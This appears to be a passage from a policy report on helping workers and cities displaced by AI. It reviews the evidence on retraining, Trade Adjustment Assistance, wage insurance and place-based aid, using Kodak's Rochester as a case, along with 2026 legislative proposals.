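The early figures do not show that the swing to the Democrats was largest among graduates, as it should have been if exposed professionals had led it. Hopkins found that Democrats improved among white voters without degrees and among everyone else too. The Center for American Progress' *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* found a similar shift in nearly every Senate race. The think tank is aligned with the Democrats, but Jacobin, which argues that the party's class problem remains, bases its case on a comparison with 2018 and on who turned out. CBS News attributed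 the result mainly to inflation and household finances. These breakdowns are by education, which is only a rough guide to AI exposure, since surgeons and financial analysts both have degrees but differ in exposure.

The election was not a fair test of Chakravorti's prediction either, because AI had displaced few professionals by then. Some people at the start of their careers were already worried about AI, however. Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* panel that younger union members in Michigan feared going into debt to learn a skill that AI would then make worthless. Mills also reported that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily had heard the same from student programmers. But young adults vote less than the suburban professionals on whom the prediction of a revolt depends.

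## Which policy responses have worked?

Governments have tried to help displaced workers for more than sixty years. Of the measures that researchers have tested carefully, two have worked well. One is training for jobs that employers are already trying to fill. The other is wage insurance, which tops up people's pay when they take a lower-paid new job. Neither has reached more than a small share of displaced workers. The evidence on help for towns and regions is weaker, and almost nobody has evaluated what Rochester did.

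### Retraining in general

Training programmes are hard to evaluate because people choose whether to enrol. Those who enrol may be more determined than other laid-off workers, which makes the training look more effective than it is, or they may enrol because they have no job offers, which makes it look less effective.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) cites a review of 97 evaluations, which found that training often seems useless in the short run but has positive effects after a few years. The effects are usually small, partly because the programmes are small. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, finds that when people lose long-held jobs, most of their lost income comes from lower pay in the next job rather than from months without work. It concludes that federal programmes have too little money to offset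 much of that loss. For example, if an engineer's pay falls by $15,000 a year and the government buys her a $5,000 course, even an excellent return of 10% a year adds only $500 a year to her pay.

Job search help, such as interview practice and advice on vacancies, costs much less and has clearer effects on earnings and employment. But it doesn't create jobs, so it would have suited Kodak's accountants, whose skills other firms wanted, better than its emulsion chemists.

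### Training for jobs that already exist

Sector training providers ask employers in one industry which jobs they need to fill, then train people for those jobs. Researchers have tested several such programmes in randomised trials, where a lottery decides which applicants get a place, so any later pay gap between those who got a place and those who didn't comes from the programme or from chance. Quartz reports earnings gains of 11% to 40% from programmes such as WorkAdvance and Project QUEST.

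Project QUEST, which trains people in San Antonio, Texas, for health care jobs, is one of the few tested responses to the loss of a local employer. Community groups set it up after Levi Strauss closed a clothing plant in the city in 1990. Nine years after enrolling, participants were earning over $5,000 a year more than they would have otherwise. The programme cost roughly $10,000 a person, so two years of that gain would cover it.

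The results may not apply to laid-off professionals. Most participants had low incomes, and many programmes accept only applicants who pass tests and interviews. An engineer on $90,000 would have to do very well in a new field to match her old salary. The trials were also small, and a city that trained thousands of people for the same few occupations could run out of vacancies.

Rochester had enough vacancies for a large programme of this kind, because its schools, clinics and hospitals were adding tens of thousands of jobs as Kodak shrank. A coating-machine operator who trained as a nurse could have taken one of them. AI makes it harder to choose which sector to train people for. Per Scholas in New York, the provider with the best results in the WorkAdvance trial, trained people for computer support, which is work that AI can now do.

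### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main American programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created it in 1962. In its later form, a group of laid-off workers petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused their layoffs. If so, the government paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained.

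Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes how politics repeatedly disrupted the trade adjustment programme. Officials approved none of the 26 applications in its first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and nearly 700,000 workers were approved in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%.

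The most cited evaluation of the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, published by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. It compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not taken part. After four years, participants had almost caught up in pay and employment, but they had not made up for the earnings they lost while training.

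Hyman used a better method and reached a more favourable result. Some investigators approve many more petitions than others do, even within the same industry, and the department assigns cases to them more or less at random. Similar groups of workers can therefore have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman found, from the records of about 300,000 workers, that those who got help gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who had not retrained. A third of that gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

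The two studies' results differ partly because of timing. Mathematica's participants spent up to two or three years in training and then looked for work in the aftermath of the Great Recession, so four years was too short to measure the benefit. Mathematica also acknowledged that participants might have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not record, a problem that Hyman's design largely avoids.

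The programme's effect on earnings faded, and after ten years participants earned the same each year as the comparison group. The fading occurred only in states with short courses, which suggests that brief vocational training goes out of date. That matters less to a 55-year-old, who will soon retire, than to a 35-year-old. Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits about $15,000, so two years of help cost about $50,000, roughly what participants gained. Hyman estimates a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year. He considers this a minimum, because some workers who qualified never took up the help.

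The programme's bigger failure was that it helped so few people. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million jobs, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. It gave communities even less help. A fund for counties that lost jobs to NAFTA received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out.

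Help seems to have softened the political reaction where it arrived. Leibenluft describes a study of the 2004 election by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, which found that voters punished the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where the government had rejected more applications for help. Another study found that counties with higher approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly lower share of the vote in 2016. Counties with more approvals may differ in other ways, so this evidence on voting is weaker than Hyman's evidence on earnings.

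The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers when its authorisation ran out on 30 June 2022 (Department of Labor, 2022). By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting decisions that the Department of Labor could not legally make, according to the United Steelworkers union's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Congress still funds help for people who were already receiving it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A bill to revive the programme, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), has 29 sponsors, all Democrats, but has not moved since it went to a House committee in March 2026 (LegiScan).

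Under a similar programme for AI, it would be hard to prove that AI had caused a job loss. An investigator can check import figures for shoes, but few employers can say how many clerks they would have hired without AI. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for people displaced by AI only as a supplement. He points out that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid person displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid one laid off for another reason.

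### Wage insurance

From 2009, workers aged 50 or over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could choose wage insurance instead of training. If their new job paid less than the old one, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to estimate the scheme's effects on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are much alike, so a sudden change in outcomes at 50 probably comes from wage insurance. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose petitions the department had rejected.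 Those workers could get disability benefits but not wage insurance.

Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than ineligible workers. That gap had closed after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, a gain of 26%, not counting the insurance payments. Almost all of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself, because the government paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

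Wage insurance has produced the best result of any measure aimed at displaced workers, and its effect did not vary with education or local unemployment. But the scheme excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so it provides little evidence about professionals. An engineer who went from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing. Replacing half of her lost pay, as the scheme did for eligible workers, would cost $25,000 a year, and she might have taken the $70,000 job anyway. The savings could also be smaller outside Trade Adjustment Assistance, because workers in that program without wage insurance received long and costly benefits. If a government offered wage insurance to everyone, insured workers might take jobs that others would have filled, as the researchers acknowledge.

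Other countries' schemes did less well, mainly because few people used them. A Canadian experiment paid 75% of lost wages, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. A German scheme required people to apply before they started their new job. In the American study, over 40% of those who returned to work took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded many of them.

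Wage insurance did not make people more likely to move or to change industry. That is an advantage for a city that wants to keep its people, though it may disappoint economists who want workers to leave declining places. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on pay and employment. If so, wage insurance is the better choice, because workers don't have to spend two years out of work.

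| Measure | How researchers tested it | Effect on earnings | Cost or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector training | randomised trials | up 11% to 40% | roughly $10,000 a person for Project QUEST |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 2012 evaluation | matched comparison over 4 years | lower in total, because of time spent training | net cost to society of $53,802 a person |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman | lenient and strict investigators, 10 years | up about $50,000 in total, then no further gain | return of 0% to 9.1% a year |
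| Wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues | workers just above and below age 50 | up over $18,000 in 4 years | pays for itself |

### Help with moving

Barreto and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of people move between regions each year in most rich countries. Several governments pay unemployed people to take work elsewhere. Austria, for example, offers up to €260 a month for travel and €400 a month for a second home. But people also need affordable housing, childcare, and a licence that the new region recognises, and Barreto and colleagues expect little from a policy that removes only one of these barriers.

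Such grants are small compared with the value a professional's house in a company town can lose when the main employer cuts staff.

The strongest evidence that policy can get people to move comes from training programs rather than grants. In counties with above-average unemployment, Hyman found that Trade Adjustment Assistance made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to leave their commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. That helped the workers, but the hardest-hit areas lost some of the people the government had paid to train.

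### Nokia's Bridge programme and European aid

From 2011, Nokia's Bridge programme helped staff in shrinking units before they left, offering them another job inside the company, help in finding one elsewhere, training, or a grant to start a business. Sandra Sucher and Shalene Gupta described the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. On the day their jobs ended, 60% of about 18,000 people in 13 countries knew what they would do next, and participants founded about 1,000 firms. The programme cost roughly €50 million, or €2,800 a person.

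These figures are impressive, but they have no comparison group. Many of Nokia's engineers would have found work or started firms without help. Former Nokia workers in Finland did worse than similar people laid off by other firms nearby, though they might have done even worse without Bridge.

The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays for training and job-search help after mass layoffs. It gave Finland about €5 million for some 3,700 people who had worked at Nokia's Salo plant or its suppliers, roughly €1,400 each. Salo went on to lose more than a quarter of its jobs. A grant of that size might help a worker find a job in Turku, the nearest big city, but it could not replace a town's main industry.

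The Finnish cases suggest that the employer is often best placed to act early, because it knows who will lose their jobs months before any public agency does. This only works if the employer is solvent. Kodak was insolvent by 2012, but an insurer that saves money through AI should be solvent.

### Tax incentives, large plants and universities

Place-based policy is public help aimed at a location rather than at individuals. American cities and states mostly spend it on tax breaks for employers, which look cheaper than they are. Timothy Bartik, the Upjohn Institute economist whose low multipliers fit Rochester best, reviewed the evidence in 2018. He concluded that incentives change the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. The rest would have come, stayed or expanded anyway. So the true cost of a job is

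cost per extra job = cost per promised job ÷ share of firms that the incentive persuades

In a 2020 study of large incentive deals with individual firms, Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar found that the average deal promised about 1,500 jobs and cost more than $100,000 a job. At $100,000 a job, each extra job costs $400,000 if a quarter of the firms chose their location because of the incentive, and $1 million if a tenth did. The job-training program Project QUEST could train about 40 people for $400,000.

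Large plants might justify a higher subsidy if they also help the firms around them. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti tested this in 2010 by comparing counties that won a big new plant with the counties that came second. Five years later, existing factories in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the runner-up counties. Slattery and Zidar used a similar comparison for later deals and found that winners gained jobs in the plant's own industry, but found no strong evidence of wider growth. For a city that has just lost its main employer, a single large plant also recreates the dependence on one firm that caused the trouble.

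Public investment in universities and infrastructure has a somewhat better record. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that when stock-market gains let American universities spend more, pay at other local employers rose, especially where the university did a lot of research. Barreto and colleagues cite evidence that investment by the Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams and power lines in the rural South from the 1930s, and by the European Union's regional funds raised productivity in the places they targeted. How long such gains last is uncertain. Manufacturing jobs in the Tennessee Valley kept growing for decades after the federal money ended, but Patrick Kline and Moretti estimated that losses elsewhere in the country cancelled out the region's gain from having more industry in one place.

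Local growth can come partly at the expense of other places. If Rochester pays a lens maker to move 300 jobs from Buffalo, Rochester gains those jobs but the region gains none. An evaluation that compares the two cities would count 600 jobs, because it would add Buffalo's loss to Rochester's gain.

### What Rochester tried

Most supporters of Rochester's many programmes judge them by the money raised or the number of firms taking part. Atteridge and Strambo found "little critical reflection" in the literature on any of the policies that may have helped new firms start after Kodak's decline.

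The reuse of Kodak's main factory site is the most tangible result. Eastman Business Park has about 50 buildings on 1,200 acres, with a power plant, water treatment and a private railway, so new firms do not have to build their own. In 2012, 6,200 people worked there, half for Kodak and half for 35 other companies. By 2013, about 45 companies other than Kodak employed at least 4,500 people there.

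Those 4,500 jobs equal about 8% of the 55,000 that Kodak cut, and many were not new. Some tenants were businesses that Kodak had sold or spun off, whose staff stayed at the site under a new employer. Others might have opened elsewhere in the area without the park. The site was also polluted. Under a settlement with the US government, Kodak paid the first $49 million of the clean-up and New York State agreed to pay up to the next $49 million, with any further cost split between them. Some manufacturers that needed heavy utilities probably stayed in Rochester because of the park, but nobody has estimated how many.

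Business support is even harder to judge. High Tech Rochester, a non-profit, ran incubators, which give new firms cheap space and advice. In 2006 the region won a four-year federal grant for economic development, and in 2011 state officials awarded about $70 million to local projects. Former Kodak staff started firms, but these seem to employ few people. A fair test would compare firms that got a place in an incubator with those that narrowly missed one, but no such study of Rochester seems to exist.

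AIM Photonics, a national centre for chips that use light to carry information, is the clearest attempt to build on Kodak's skills. In 2015 the federal government chose New York for the centre and committed $110 million, and the state promised $250 million more. The centre tests and packages chips in Rochester. There appears to be no published estimate of how many jobs it has added to the local photonics industry, which is small but pays well.

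The newest programme is a federal technology hub for semiconductors, which Rochester shares with Buffalo and Syracuse. Morris describes a coalition of more than a hundred organisations with a $40 million award. The three metro areas have about 2.9 million people, so the award comes to about $14 per person. At $100,000 a job, it would pay for 400 jobs. Morris warned in March 2025 that coordinating so many partners could be costly and that the money was at risk because President Trump had urged Congress to end the law that funded it. That May the Commerce Department withdrew a later round of hub grants, which had gone to other regions. It is unclear how much of the $40 million has since reached the three cities, and the hub is too new to evaluate.

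The city has also tried to reduce poverty directly, through loans to small businesses, support for worker-owned firms, and job training for school students who want to become paramedics or firefighters. An anti-poverty initiative coordinates public and charitable spending. Atteridge and Strambo cite census estimates that poverty in the city fell by roughly 1% between 2014 and 2016. The national poverty rate fell from 14.8% to 12.7% over the same two years, so the city's improvement is not evidence that its programmes worked.

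### Should help go to people or to places?

Many economists would rather help people than places, for example through wage insurance, which goes to workers who lost pay wherever they live. A local tax break goes to a company that may hire newcomers, and some of the benefit goes to landlords through higher rents. Areas that recovered from the China shock did so largely by employing people who had not lost factory jobs, so a subsidy that speeds up that kind of recovery may do little for a laid-off 55-year-old coating engineer.

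Helping a declining place can also lower total output if it draws talent away from more productive places. Moretti calculated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if inventors in each field were spread evenly across cities. Moving fewer inventors would reduce output much less. Suppose one city has 10,000 inventors and another has 1,000, and output per inventor rises with the size of the cluster at the rate Moretti estimated (an elasticity of 0.066). If 1,000 inventors move from the large city to the small one, the cities' combined output falls by about 1%, while the small city's output more than doubles.

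That 1% depends on an estimate that Michael Wiebe's re-examination has put in doubt. If bigger clusters don't make inventors more productive, moving inventors to Rochester causes no national loss. But Rochester also benefits less than promised, because its other inventors would not gain from having more colleagues. The better argument against spreading money thinly is that a small award split among many cities may be too little to build a cluster in any of them. The $40 million split among three metro areas may be an example.

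The main argument for helping places is that few people move. Displaced workers who stay need local employers who will hire them, and programmes for individuals do not create those employers. Job losses also hurt people who never worked for the employer, such as shopkeepers, children in local schools and elderly relatives, and these people do not qualify for retraining. Barreto and colleagues note that some workers want to remain in their communities, an idea often called the "right to stay".

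Governments can resolve most of the disagreement over whether to help people or places by doing both, as Barreto and colleagues recommend. They cite evidence that spending on job placement and training reduced the effect of Chinese imports on local employment, so helping people can also help a place. Wage insurance does this too, since recipients return to work sooner and mostly stay where they are. Hyman and colleagues suggest that governments could target it at particular areas. A city with one dominant employer would be a sensible place to start.

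The OECD chapter also recommends that regions reduce their dependence on one industry before a shock. Waterloo did this, mostly through students' start-ups, but not as insurance against BlackBerry's decline. It is hard to persuade a city to pay for alternatives while its main employer is doing well.

### What politicians and researchers proposed for AI in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 would improve unemployment insurance. In October, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Senate Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, which some do not. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

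Longer unemployment benefits keep households spending, which would help local shops as well as the unemployed. But the 8.5% threshold would do little for a company town, because extended benefits normally depend on unemployment across the whole state. If State Farm cut 6,500 jobs in Bloomington-Normal, the local economy would suffer badly, but the Illinois unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

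The bill would also pay people a wage while they retrain. This resembles the extended benefits in Trade Adjustment Assistance, so Hyman's findings are the best guide to what it might achieve, and they suggest worthwhile gains that fade if the courses are short. The bill would expand short-time compensation too, under which employers cut everyone's hours instead of laying off some staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. This suits a temporary slump like Boeing's better than a permanent decline like Kodak's. The bill's jobseeker allowance could help more with AI's effects on employment if it covers people who have never worked, because a hiring freeze mostly hurts graduates who have not qualified for ordinary unemployment benefits.

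Wage insurance has the best evidence and appears in several plans. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, would offer it to older workers who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. Robert Litan, an economist who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, estimates the cost of a broader scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026). Under either plan, policymakers would have to decide whether to cover professionals, whom the American wage insurance scheme largely left out.

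Other proposals are mainly about who should pay. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. The fund's value would depend on the training it buys. The randomised trials support courses built around real vacancies, while general courses have a much weaker record. Brookings lists further ideas, including taxes on companies' use of AI, changes to tax rules that favour machines over staff, and public wealth funds that would give citizens a share of AI profits. A wealth fund would spread the gains, but equal dividends would give no extra help to the cities that lose the most jobs.

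Several lawmakers want better information first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in late 2025 that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes another bipartisan push for better data. New York State has already tried a simple reporting rule. Since March 2025, its mass layoff form has included a checkbox for AI or automation as a cause, and no employer ticked it in the first few months. Reporting rules would work better if they used payroll records, which also show jobs that employers never refilled.

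Brookings researchers have differed on how much to do. *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts uneven effects and favors targeted measures over sweeping intervention. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Wage insurance, for example, is a buffer because it softens the loss. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the scale of displacement is no reason to wait. The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports that view, since Congress expanded the program most in 2009, when China's export boom was almost over.

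All the tested forms of help for workers depend on there being other jobs to go to. Wage insurance speeds up a return to work, and sector training fills vacancies that employers already have. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concedes that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, retraining, job matching and help with moving may not be enough to restore full employment. It says that governments would then have to consider how fast companies should introduce the technology. Nobody has tried slowing the introduction of AI, so the policy has not been evaluated. In Rochester, at least, the slow pace of Kodak's decline probably helped workers more than any programme did.
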